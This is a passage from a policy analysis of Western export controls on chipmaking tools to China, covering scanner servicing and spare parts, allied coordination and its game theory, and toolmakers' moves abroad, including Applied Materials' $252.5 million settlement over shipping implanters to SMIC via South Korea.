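All those discharges wear out the chamber. The line-narrowing module also wears out. It keeps the light within an extremely narrow band of wavelengths, because the lens would blur a broader one. Tsushima, also writing about Gigaphoton's lasers, says that a laser's downtime depends closely on how long its consumable parts last, and that a steadier wavelength improves focus and overlay. A worn module could therefore lower a fab's yield well before the laser stops working.

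If the supply of new parts ended, a fab would first use up its spares, then perhaps take parts from other scanners, and then need another supplier. James reports that Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American firm Coherent hold more than 80% of the market for these lasers. American law applies directly to Cymer, which is based in California, while Gigaphoton answers to the Japanese government. Cutting off only Cymer's parts would disrupt the scanners that use its lasers, but a fab might be able to replace the whole laser with one from Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds the MATCH Act too vague to tell whether either company could still deliver lasers for a scanner that ASML is no longer allowed to service.

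The main Chinese candidate is Beijing RSLaser. James says it has a prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second, meant for scanners that make 90 nm and 65 nm chips. If each pulse carried as much energy as one from a laser firing 6,000 pulses a second, the wafer would receive light at two-thirds of the normal rate, so each exposure would take 50% longer. A scanner that normally handles 275 wafers an hour would handle between 183 and 275, depending on how much of its time it spends on exposure.

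A fab could accept that loss if the alternative were an idle scanner. The replacement laser would also have to hold its wavelength as steadily as the original and work with ASML's control software, which may be harder than matching the original's speed. These difficulties make light sources one of the better targets for a ban on parts, if Japan joins in.

### Local engineers and unofficial parts

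ChinaTalk doubts that the machines would stop suddenly, mainly because the people who fix them would stay. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their field engineers in China, and toolmakers often use subcontractors, which would be Chinese companies. If the foreign firms left, fabs could hire the same people at higher pay. The US rule would not stop these workers, because they are not US persons. But ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere, and their work would be harder to replace. Former employees would also lose access to colleagues at headquarters and to the company's stock of parts.

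According to Tom's Hardware, independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, carried out the reported upgrades to older ASML scanners, using some parts from machines dismantled outside China. Since these engineers can fit a better wafer stage, they can probably also replace a broken one.

Chinese fabs could also buy copied parts. ChinaTalk says that unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry and that some work from leaked designs. Copying is likely to work better for a chuck or a valve than for a scanner's lenses. Second-hand scanner parts are scarce, and every Chinese fab would be competing for them if official parts were banned.

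### What happened at YMTC

In October 2022, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began pulling their staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reported that dozens of support staff left and planned tool upgrades stopped. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* included the words "No More 3D NAND", referring to the company's main product. Before the withdrawal, YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could.

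YMTC kept making 3D NAND. In 2023 it was working with Chinese toolmakers to replace Lam's parts, including electrostatic chucks, and looking for foreign firms outside the United States to maintain its machines, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. A person familiar with the effort said that without replacement parts and maintenance, the company's yields would be "gradually undermined". According to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024), by September 2024 YMTC had moved major production steps to tools from the Chinese firms AMEC, Naura and Piotech, though it still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam. It had also released new generations of memory that could compete with those of Samsung and Micron.

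The damage was clearer in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions* reports that the research firm TechInsights found YMTC's tools showing signs of age. Without outside help to calibrate its production tools, the company had to use research engineers to adjust them, which slows the move from a new design to mass production. YMTC's share of the world market passed 5% in 2023 but had fallen below that by the second quarter of 2025.

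It is unclear how much of this decline came from losing service, because YMTC also couldn't buy the American tools it needed to expand. TechInsights gives the lack of those tools as the main reason for YMTC's falling share. Even so, the factory was still running after nearly three years without American engineers.

SMIC's most advanced fab, SMIC South, offers similar evidence. McGuire says it is completely cut off from American technology, yet it has kept running, added capacity and improved its yields, with help from Dutch and Japanese tools and maintenance. Because of that help, neither case establishes what would happen to scanners if they lost parts and service. The American firms mainly make deposition, etching and inspection tools. Chinese companies already build many deposition and etching tools, but they have no proven replacement for an ASML immersion scanner.

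### A slow loss of output

Ending service could reduce chip output faster than ending sales, even if scanners deteriorated gradually rather than breaking down completely. Suppose that poor maintenance cut each scanner's working time from 500 hours a month to 400 and lowered the yield of Huawei's AI dies from 35% to 30%. The number of good dies would fall by about 31%. On the assumptions used earlier for China's fleet, a sales ban would leave the fleet only 14% smaller after a year.

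But Chinese fabs would choose which production to cut. Huawei's plan for 2026 needs only about two of China's roughly 300 scanners. If a third of the scanners stopped working, chipmakers could keep the best machines on AI chips, strip the broken ones for parts and make fewer ordinary chips. This would take some cooperation between companies, and parts from one model may not fit another. Still, with state support and far more scanners than Huawei needs, a gradual decline would probably reduce China's output of chips for cars and appliances long before it cut Huawei's present output.

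The effect on future growth could be much larger. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take more than 100 scanners doing nothing else, and China would struggle to assign that many if its fleet were shrinking. Much depends on how quickly the machines fail. If they all stopped within a year, China would have only its few domestic immersion scanners. If the fleet declined over a decade, Chinese firms would have time to develop their own lasers, parts and perhaps whole scanners.

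### What supplier countries would give up

ASML earned €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from service and upgrades, by James's figures, though the service figure covers customers worldwide. ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China provides as much as 25% of a company's income. That looks too high for ASML today, since China accounted for about 14% of its sales that quarter.

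Governments could also lose information. An engineer who works inside a fab every week can see how many machines are running and whether anyone has moved or modified them. Dutch officials, who have to judge how a buyer will use a part, need this kind of information. American toolmakers have had no engineers inside China's advanced fabs since 2022, so the Dutch and Japanese firms' staff are among the few outsiders left.

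A service ban could make it harder for ASML to detect attempts to copy its machines. According to an unconfirmed account in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025), engineers in China damaged an ASML scanner while studying how it worked and had to ask the company for support. If that is true, the request would have given ASML a chance to discover the copying attempt. Under a service ban, the owners would have had to repair the scanner themselves or do without it, and ASML might never have found out.

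What engineers know about the fabs they service helps export controls only if they pass it on and officials act on it. Dutch and Japanese firms currently service fabs that are widely known to make advanced chips, so the information doesn't seem to be restraining much. It would be more useful under an international agreement on AI chips, because inspectors would want to know how many scanners each fab was running.

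A ban limited to advanced fabs, like the existing American one, would leave foreign engineers in China's other factories, where they could still watch for missing machines and parts. But those factories would also keep receiving spare parts, and some could pass them on to the advanced fabs.

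## What happens when one supplier country acts alone?

A country that stops selling a tool to China loses the revenue at once. It can cut off China's supply on its own if no other country makes a comparable tool. If a firm in another country sells one, that firm can fill the order instead, and the first country loses the customer to a competitor.

### Two countries that both make etchers

Suppose two countries make equally good etchers, and toolmakers in each earn $4 billion a year in profit from China. If only one country bans sales, the other's toolmakers gain $3 billion of the profit it gives up. China can't replace the etchers that earned the other $1 billion, because those toolmakers can't build enough machines. Suppose also that each government values the added security from China having fewer etchers at $0.6 billion for every $1 billion of profit that no toolmaker earns.

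| | Country B sells | Country B bans sales |
|---|---|---|
| Country A sells | A gets 4.0, B gets 4.0 | A gets 7.6, B gets 0.6 |
| Country A bans sales | A gets 0.6, B gets 7.6 | A gets 4.8, B gets 4.8 |

If both countries ban sales, China goes without $8 billion worth of tools, an outcome each government values at $4.8 billion. Both are better off than if both sold, but each would do even better by selling while the other bans. A country that bans alone ends up with almost nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both will sell unless they can bind each other.

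The outcome depends on the value each government puts on security per $1 billion of lost business. Below $0.5 billion, both prefer to keep selling. Between $0.5 billion and $1 billion, they face the dilemma above. Between $1 billion and $4 billion, each will ban sales if it is sure the other will too, so a credible promise is enough. A government will ban sales regardless of what the other does only if the value is above $4 billion.

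The United States acted first, in October 2022, but it was counting on other countries to follow. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) quotes an American official who said the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

EUV scanners are a different problem because only ASML makes them. If the Dutch government bans $4 billion in sales to China, no other supplier can replace any of them. At $0.6 billion in security for each $1 billion in sales denied to China, the Dutch gain $2.4 billion in security but still end up $1.6 billion behind. The United States and Japan gain $2.4 billion each without giving up any sales. The Netherlands bears the whole cost of a benefit that all three countries share, so the other two have good reason to persuade or pay it to impose the ban.

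Washington chose to persuade the Dutch. In 2019 American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on what China might do with ASML's technology, and that July the Dutch government cancelled a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC. An internal Dutch defence ministry memo of October 2020 concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO country more likely to face advanced weapons one day. In the example, such intelligence raises the value the Dutch put on security. Once that value passes $1 billion per $1 billion of lost sales, they would ban EUV exports for their own sake.

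Immersion DUV is close to the EUV case, since Nikon is ASML's only rival and a small one. Etching and deposition are much more like the two-country example. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials, so an American ban on those tools needs Japan's help to work.

### How the three countries' rules came to overlap

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls in March 2023, after a reported deal with Washington earlier that year. Japan's took effect that July and the Netherlands' in September, and Chinese fabs used the delay to buy more tools. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

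| Date | Country | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Netherlands | Cancels licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC | CSIS |
| October 2022 | United States | Controls tools for advanced chips, and Americans' work at advanced Chinese fabs | Allen and Goldston |
| July 2023 | Japan | Controls on 23 types of tool take effect | Allen and Goldston |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Controls on advanced tools take effect, including better immersion scanners | Allen and Goldston |
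| July 2024 | Germany | Adds wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national list | Allen and Goldston |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds less advanced immersion scanners | Allen and Goldston |
| September 2024 | Japan | Adds scanning electron microscopes and technology for the newest type of transistor | Allen and Goldston |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends controls to many foreign-made tools, but exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands | House Select Committee on the CCP |
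| January 2025 | Japan | Announces 21 more items, including advanced tools | Allen and Goldston |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Controls on more measuring and testing equipment, and on related software, take effect | Allen and Goldston |

The later rounds followed each other more closely. The Dutch additions of April 2025 took effect four months after the American rules of December 2024.

According to McGuire, the allies' countrywide lists matched the American one by November 2025. The biggest gap in all of them was that some immersion scanners could still be sold to much of China. The Dutch rule for these machines is broader on paper than the American one because it covers every buyer, not only certain fabs, but Dutch officials can still approve the sales.

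The allies' rules differ more from the American ones when a listed company or an advanced fab is involved. American firms need a licence to send such a fab any tool, but Dutch and Japanese firms need one only for certain advanced tools. The allies also restrict servicing and sales of parts much less.

### What allied laws permit

Some of these gaps come from limits in allies' laws. Allen and Goldston compared the legal powers of the United States and its allies and found that every ally can control exports of listed items, but few can do much else.

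| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tools that no international agreement lists | Yes, for China alone if it wishes | Yes, but for all destinations | Yes, but for all destinations |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | No, except through EU sanctions | Only for companies linked to weapons of mass destruction or some military uses |
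| Restrict unlisted goods by their use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking in China | Mass-destruction weapons, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Mass-destruction weapons and some military uses |
| Restrict what its citizens do for foreign fabs | Yes | Not for chipmaking | Not for chipmaking |

The Dutch government can list tools under Article 9 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Article 9 lets a member state control items that the EU as a whole does not, for reasons of public security. Japan relies on a foreign trade law from 1949. The EU can oblige member states to require a licence, but they are free to approve every application, so it can't make the Dutch government refuse a sale. EU sanctions could name a Chinese fab, but every member state would have to agree.

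The gap in controls on servicing exists partly because countries interpret similar rules differently. American law already restricted what US citizens and companies could do to help others build weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS declared that helping China make advanced chips could count as such help, which brought chip engineers under the rule. The Netherlands and Japan have similar rules, but they don't accept that these cover making advanced chips.

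The sources disagree on whether the allies restrict particular buyers. The House Select Committee says both countries limit some tools by end user, while Allen and Goldston found that no ally had publicly imposed such controls on Chinese chip firms. Both may be right, because an official reviewing each application can refuse SMIC repeatedly without publishing a list. Other exporters then have no way of knowing which customers to avoid.

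The law only partly explains the delay. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 rest on powers that both governments already had, so they could have acted sooner. Allen and Goldston leave open whether to blame clumsy American diplomacy or a lack of will in the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both governments had reasons to hesitate. China bought about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking tools in the first three quarters of 2024, and its ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that China "won't just swallow this".

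### Did Dutch and Japanese firms take American sales?

The House Select Committee collected sales data from all five big toolmakers. It looked in particular at "restricted" companies, meaning those on at least one of three US government lists and their known affiliates. From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to companies that were on a list at the time. The three American toolmakers' sales to such companies fell by 56%. The committee concluded that Dutch and Japanese firms had expanded where American firms limited their sales.

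That looks like backfilling, but sales to China were also booming in general. The committee's figures show that restricted companies' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's China revenue rose by half. If sales to those companies tripled, the two firms' total China revenue must have roughly doubled. (McGuire's testimony says total China revenue grew by only 50%, but the committee's report gives that figure for the share.) General growth therefore explains a doubling of sales to restricted companies, and a shift towards those buyers explains the rest of the increase.

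| Sales to China | 2022 | 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American toolmakers, to restricted companies | About $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion | House Select Committee on the CCP; 2022 calculated |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron, to restricted companies | Under $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion | House Select Committee on the CCP; 2022 calculated |
| American toolmakers, to all of China | About $14 billion | About $21 billion | Estimated from the committee's and McGuire's figures |
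| ASML and Tokyo Electron, to all of China | About $8.5 billion | About $17 billion | Estimated from the committee's and McGuire's figures |

American toolmakers lost about $1 billion a year in sales to restricted companies, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion. So at least $1.8 billion of that gain didn't come from sales the Americans lost. ASML made $3 billion of the $4.2 billion in sales in 2024, mostly from lithography machines that no American firm sells. Those lithography sales matter a great deal for China's chip output, but they didn't take business from Lam or Applied Materials.

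Tokyo Electron, the firm that could have replaced American suppliers, sold restricted companies $1.23 billion worth of equipment in 2024. It presumably sold them some in 2022 too, so its gain was less than $1.23 billion, and perhaps close to what the American firms lost.

The growing list of restricted companies also distorts the comparison. The United States added the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, so a routine sale to YMTC in 2023 counted as a new sale to a restricted company even if YMTC had bought the same things for years. That inflates the growth at ASML and Tokyo Electron. But the list grew for American firms too, and their sales fell. This contrast is the best evidence of backfilling in the data. A note in the committee's own report instead gives a 16% rise in American sales to restricted companies. If that figure is right, the evidence is somewhat weaker, but the Dutch and Japanese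 firms' sales still grew far faster.

American firms also made up for lost orders with other sales inside China. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington listed only later rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of these later-listed companies were buying for the ones already listed. If so, a restricted chipmaker could have kept getting Lam's tools through another company instead of turning to Tokyo Electron.

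China's total purchases from the five toolmakers rose by 66% over the two years, which also does not suggest that it was short of suppliers. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped machines China had ordered in 2021 and 2022 because customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023. Fabs buying ahead of new controls would have added to the rise.

Some backfilling probably happened, mostly by Tokyo Electron and worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. McGuire says that allied firms replaced American ones at several advanced fabs, but doesn't give the allied firms' sales figures. Settling the question would require comparing a fab's orders for the same kind of tool before and after the fab was listed.

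American toolmakers care whether a competitor has taken their customers. But if the purpose of the control is to limit China's output of AI chips, a scanner that ASML sells to SMIC matters just as much as an etcher that replaces one of Lam's.

### Why Wassenaar can't close the gaps

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can block an addition to its control list. Russia has blocked important controls on emerging technologies, according to the European Commission. Members can usually add items only once a year, and Allen and Goldston say an addition can take up to three years even when things go well. The founding document says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China.

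Its membership also leaves out several countries where toolmakers have factories, as CSET pointed out in 2022. Singapore, Israel and Taiwan follow its lists closely, but Malaysia, where Lam has its largest plant, does not.

Some members have begun to work around Russia by adopting matching national controls on items that Wassenaar has not listed, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". This is quicker, but each government still chooses its own items, dates and licensing policy, which is how the present gaps arose.

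### CoCom and the quiet propellers

From 1950 to 1994 the Western allies had a group better suited to the job, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and they kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom also worked by consensus, but none of the countries it targeted was a member.

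A single sale could still defeat CoCom's export controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union several large milling machines whose cutting heads could move along nine axes. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computerised controllers. With this equipment, the Soviet Union could shape propellers precisely enough to make its submarines quieter and harder for Western navies to track. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, but Toshiba Machine got it past Japanese officials by describing the machines as a simpler model.

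The affair became public in 1987. Experts disagreed about how much harm it did, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. In 1988 Congress nevertheless banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Japan tightened its foreign trade law and set up a centre to help exporters follow the rules.

Unlike Toshiba Machine, which broke the law, ASML and Tokyo Electron have sold to Chinese fabs legally in recent years. If the Netherlands and Japan copied the American rules word for word, those sales would end, but a dishonest exporter or a careless licensing office could still let a machine through. Restraint by the other supplier countries does little to stop a buyer who needs only a few machines. In this respect mask writers are a bigger worry than etchers, because a buyer needs fewer of them.

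### What a regime of supplier countries would need

In 2022, CSET recommended a smaller group of the United States, Japan and a handful of other allies. The hardest choice is whom to admit, because every extra member can slow a decision, but any country left out can sell China the tool instead if its firms make it. One answer is to decide tool by tool and give a say only to countries that make the tool or an essential part of it. Decisions on EUV machines would then involve the Netherlands, Germany for Zeiss's mirrors, and the United States for its components. Decisions on etchers would need Japan and probably South Korea, whose toolmakers Washington brought under its own rules in December 2024 because it judged South Korea's controls too weak.

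The members would need a shared list and a shared approach to licence applications, because a common list achieves little if one government presumes denial and another approves most sales. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not presume denial for the tools it had just listed. The Dutch and Japanese governments prefer rules that name no country, but they could still coordinate with their partners. A government can require a licence for every destination and agree privately to refuse the same buyers as its partners.

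Controls should also start on the same day in every member country. The import figures for the summer of 2023 show how much fabs can buy in a gap of several months. A common date would stop them from turning to the slowest country afterwards, though they could still rush to buy before it. The members could shorten that rush by settling the details in private and announcing a control only when it takes effect, but this would be difficult because the EU and Japan publish rules well ahead.

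Sharing information makes cheating less attractive because partners notice it sooner. In the etcher example, a country that breaks the agreement gains $2.8 billion in the first year. Once its partner notices and resumes sales, both are back at $4 billion, which leaves the country that cheated $0.8 billion a year worse off than if it had kept to the agreement. If the partner takes one year to notice, that country stays ahead for about another three and a half years, and if the partner takes two, for another seven. Governments could detect cheating sooner by telling each other which licences they refuse, so that a fab refused tools by the United States can't quietly get them from Japan. They could also pool what they know about shell companies and inspect exports jointly, which might have exposed Toshiba Machine's false description sooner.

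The losses would fall unevenly. A ban on immersion scanners would cost ASML far more than any American firm, so the Dutch have a fair claim to compensation from the countries that share the benefit. The House Select Committee suggests lower tariffs and joint investment in toolmaking as compensation. The amount owed might be small if, as ASML has argued, fabs elsewhere would buy more of its machines. But Chinese retaliation could add to the losses by hitting Dutch or Japanese companies that have nothing to do with chips. A supplier country would be more willing to take that risk if the others promised to share the losses.

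Such a regime might be run through Pax Silica, an American-led pact to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. The Netherlands joined the pact in June 2026, in the same week that it was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). In November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill's restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the country would not be dictated to (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

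## Would toolmakers move production abroad to escape controls?

An American toolmaker that can't get a licence to ship a machine from Massachusetts may be able to fill the order from a factory in Singapore. An agreement among the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would not by itself prevent this, because the factory can be in a country that hasn't joined. A company could escape its home country's controls in four ways:

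- ship the tool from a factory it already owns abroad;
- move a production line to another country;
- move its headquarters, or sell the business to a foreign owner;
- design-out, which means redesigning the tool to remove the parts or technology that bring it under another country's controls.

American rules such as the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) already catch some attempts to avoid controls by moving production abroad, but the controls are easier to enforce if moving is also slow, expensive or hard to hide.

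### Where the factories are

CSET studied this question in 2022, when American controls on tools were still narrow. It took the floor area of Applied Materials' and KLA's major properties from their annual reports for 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, excluding buildings the companies identified as non-factory. It also used United Nations trade data, which assign each machine to the country where it was made, regardless of the maker's nationality, and collected companies' public statements about why they had built abroad.

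The floor-area figures suggest a large shift. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of floor area abroad rose from 13% to 40% at Applied Materials and from 0% to 67% at KLA. According to Applied's website, about half of its production was in Singapore, though CSET could not tell whether that meant half by value or by another measure.

The trade data show less of a shift abroad. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands still made most of the world's exported chipmaking tools, and the share from countries such as Singapore stayed constant between 2015 and 2020. The United States tied with Japan as the largest exporter in 2020. Both sets of figures can be right. Applied opened its Singapore factory in 2010, so much of the shift may have happened before the trade data begin. CSET also warns that exports may take years to reflect a new plant.

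Since then, American firms have expanded both abroad and at home. In June 2026, Applied opened a $500 million campus in Singapore, which Applied Materials (2026) says more than doubles its cleanroom capacity there. Gan (2026), in *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*, expected the campus to add 1,000 jobs to a local workforce of just over 2,000. It may have cost more than Applied has put into its American equipment factories over five years, which is more than $400 million. But Applied is also building a research centre in Silicon Valley that should eventually cost about $5 billion.

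Lam Research has done much the same. Its Malaysian plant, which opened in 2021, cost $225 million, according to MIDA, Malaysia's investment agency. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia* that the plant increased Lam's manufacturing floor area by nearly 50%, which would make it about a third of the total. In August 2026 Lam committed $1.5 billion to its site in Tualatin, Oregon, starting with a $620 million research laboratory (Buckley 2026, *Company that makes equipment for computer chip manufacturing commits $1.5B in Tualatin*). Both companies are adding factory space in Southeast Asia while keeping their biggest research investments in the United States.

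The table combines CSET's list with newer company filings, including KLA's *Annual report* (2026).

| Firm | Factories outside its home country | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Singapore, Taiwan, Israel, Europe | 2026 | Applied Materials |
| Lam Research | Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan, Austria | 2022 | CSET |
| KLA | Singapore, Israel, Germany, United Kingdom | 2026 | KLA |
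| ASML | Germany, United States, South Korea, China, Taiwan | 2022 | CSET |
| Tokyo Electron | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Ireland | 2022 | CSET |

Nobody seems to have updated the floor-area shares, and asset values are a poor substitute. In its accounts for October 2025, Applied Materials reported 95% of its long-lived assets in the United States and $21 million in Southeast Asia, eight months before it opened the $500 million campus. OpenCapital, a site that compiles company filings, puts 58% of KLA's property by value in the United States in mid-2025. That doesn't show KLA has moved work home since 2020, because value and floor area can differ widely.

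### Why they built there

Most of the reasons for operating abroad that CSET found in companies' public statements have nothing to do with export controls. Applied chose Singapore for its infrastructure, government support and closeness to customers in East Asia, which matters because the machines are large and expensive to ship. Lam got its Austrian plant by buying a company there in 2008. KLA's founder said that other countries had offered better tax deals than Israel, but Israel had much better engineers.

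Tax has also been a reason to produce abroad. KLA told investors in 2025 that it earned significant profits in Singapore and benefited from tax incentives there, though a new global minimum tax could shrink that benefit. Applied signed new tax agreements with Singapore in its 2025 financial year.

CSET found no public statement from a toolmaker that it had moved production to avoid trade restrictions, though it cautions that companies might not admit to such a motive. These restrictions became a serious concern only in 2018, after much of the expansion abroad. They could have played a part in Lam's Malaysian plant, which was announced in 2020, but CSET attributes that decision to skilled workers and infrastructure.

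A company that builds a factory abroad purely for its engineers and customers can still use the factory later to serve a buyer that its home government has restricted.

### Shipping from a factory that already exists

Moving production to an existing factory abroad is the cheapest and fastest way for a toolmaker to escape controls. If the factory already makes the right model, the company only has to reassign the order, which might take weeks. If it doesn't, the company has to train staff and bring in parts and test equipment first.

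According to CSET, Applied, Lam and KLA all told investors in 2020 that they could use foreign factories to keep supplying Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List. In the passages CSET quotes, the executives were less specific, and none mentioned a restricted buyer. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, spoke of flexibility between sites and said the company had gradually shifted more work to Israel and Singapore. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said "we could move things over a period of time". Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said the company already built many products in both Singapore and Texas, which helped it through disruptions such as COVID-19.

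CSET's interpretation is still plausible, because BIS had just tightened its rules on sales to military users in China. KLA's finance chief, Bren Higgins, said the new rules would not affect most of KLA's business because "most of our products are manufactured and assembled outside of the United States".

By late 2024, according to Rhodium Group, American toolmakers were suspected of deliberately avoiding the controls by selling controlled equipment to advanced Chinese fabs through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. They were also suspected of putting non-Americans in charge of the decisions to avoid the limits on US persons. Rhodium doesn't name any companies or give sales figures, so the scale is unknown. BIS wrote its December 2024 rules partly to stop the practice.

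One sign that a toolmaker is moving production abroad to escape controls would be a rise in its exports to China from Singapore or Malaysia while its direct exports from the United States fall. But a new plant built for reasons unrelated to the controls would produce the same pattern. Trade statistics also don't list buyers, so officials would need delivery records to learn which fab received each machine.

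### Moving a production line: Applied Materials in South Korea

Applied Materials tried to get around a control by moving the last stage of production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes the attempt in detail, based on the company's internal documents.

Applied used to build the main modules of its ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship them straight to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions, its trade staff began planning what they called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly assemble the modules and send them to South Korea with the remaining parts. A subsidiary there, which until then had mainly refurbished old implanters, would finish the modules, test them and ship them to China.

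On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. The company applied for licences, but its managers feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. They expected to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere.

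The first shipment from South Korea left in March 2021, three months after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. By June 2022 Applied had sent SMIC equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. BIS also counted two attempted shipments, which brought the total to 56 violations and about $126 million.

Applied's trade staff believed the machines had become foreign products because workers in South Korea had "substantially transformed" them. As the law firm Fenwick explains, the company then thought the machines contained too little controlled American content to need a licence. But substantial transformation is a customs law test that doesn't appear in the export rules. BIS decided that the machines were still American because production had started in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts came from there. Some modules had only been stored in South Korea.

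Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the equipment. BIS announced the settlement on 11 February 2026, and the penalty was the legal maximum, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026). *Applied Materials fined $252M for ignoring export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that it was also the second-largest penalty BIS has imposed. Applied must complete two audits of its export compliance. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, BIS could suspend its export privileges for three years. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the government appears not to have brought criminal charges.

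This case shows that a company worried about losing a customer can act quickly. Applied needed about six months from BIS's letter to the first shipment, during which it expanded an existing building, bought test equipment and hired a contractor. It was able to do this so quickly because it relocated very little of its production. The parts still came from Massachusetts, and Applied went on supplying every other customer from Gloucester, where it also expanded production.

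Moving more of the production abroad might have been legal at the time. SMIC's implanters also needed an outer enclosure and a unit for automation and safety, which Applied had made in Asia and shipped from Singapore. BIS agreed that American rules did not cover either one. To keep the rest of the implanter outside those rules too, Applied would have had to build it abroad largely from foreign or uncontrolled parts, which would have taken much longer.

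The case also weakens CSET's finding about motives. When CSET published it in 2022, Applied had been shipping to SMIC from South Korea since 2021. Outsiders might have noticed that a refurbishing shop was suddenly exporting new machines, but much clearer evidence was inside the company, whose software blocked shipments to SMIC until staff overrode it.

The fine may not deter others. It came nearly five years after the first shipment and was only about a quarter of what Applied's managers thought they could lose in one year.

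### Building a new factory

Lam's plant in Penang, Malaysia, gives an idea of what a larger move requires. Lam announced the site in February 2020 and planned to open it in May 2021 (SEMI, 2020). It officially opened in August 2021 with 800,000 square feet of space, and Lam expected it to have about 600 employees by the end of the year (Malay Mail, 2021). By mid-September, about a year and a half after the announcement, the plant had shipped its first modules, but Lam still had to extend production to its other advanced products (MIDA, *Lam Research strengthens global manufacturing network with largest manufacturing facility in Malaysia*, 2021).

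The cost of building a factory abroad is unlikely to stop a large toolmaker. Applied Materials' chip-equipment business had an operating margin of about 35% in its 2025 financial year. At that margin, a $500 million campus that preserved $1 billion a year in sales otherwise lost to controls would pay for itself in about 17 months. Finding suppliers and training staff are bigger obstacles, and so is the risk that Washington extends its rules to the new factory before it recovers its cost.

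A new factory is hard to hide, because governments announce it and the company advertises for staff, but it is much harder to tell which customers the factory is meant to serve. Lam added an automated warehouse in Penang in 2024 to speed deliveries to customers in Asia, according to Lam Research (2024). That is a normal commercial reason, but faster delivery of parts could also help Chinese fabs.

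### Moving the headquarters or selling the business

An American company must follow the restrictions on US persons wherever its factories are. It could free its foreign staff from some American rules by becoming a foreign company, but American rules would still cover its American engineers and parts.

Applied Materials once came close to such a move, though for other reasons. In September 2013 it agreed to merge with Tokyo Electron under a new holding company in the Netherlands, which was expected to lower the combined firm's taxes. They abandoned the merger in April 2015 because the US Justice Department objected that it would harm competition. The US government can also block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, and would have a strong reason to do so if the deal were meant to supply China.

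The foundation behind RISC-V, a free standard for designing processors, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about American trade restrictions. Moving was easier for the foundation than it would be for a toolmaker, because it had few employees and no factories. A toolmaker would also need approval from its shareholders and from regulators in several countries, so governments would know about the plan long before it took effect.

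### Would ASML or Tokyo Electron leave?

Industry experts who reviewed CSET's study said that Dutch firms had moved little production abroad. ASML in particular would gain little from moving. A scanner factory in Malaysia would still need lenses from Zeiss in Germany and, for most machines, light sources from California, and Germany or the United States could block those exports. ASML would also have to persuade thousands of specialised engineers to move, or train new ones. For now it has little reason to move, since Dutch officials still allow many of its sales to China.

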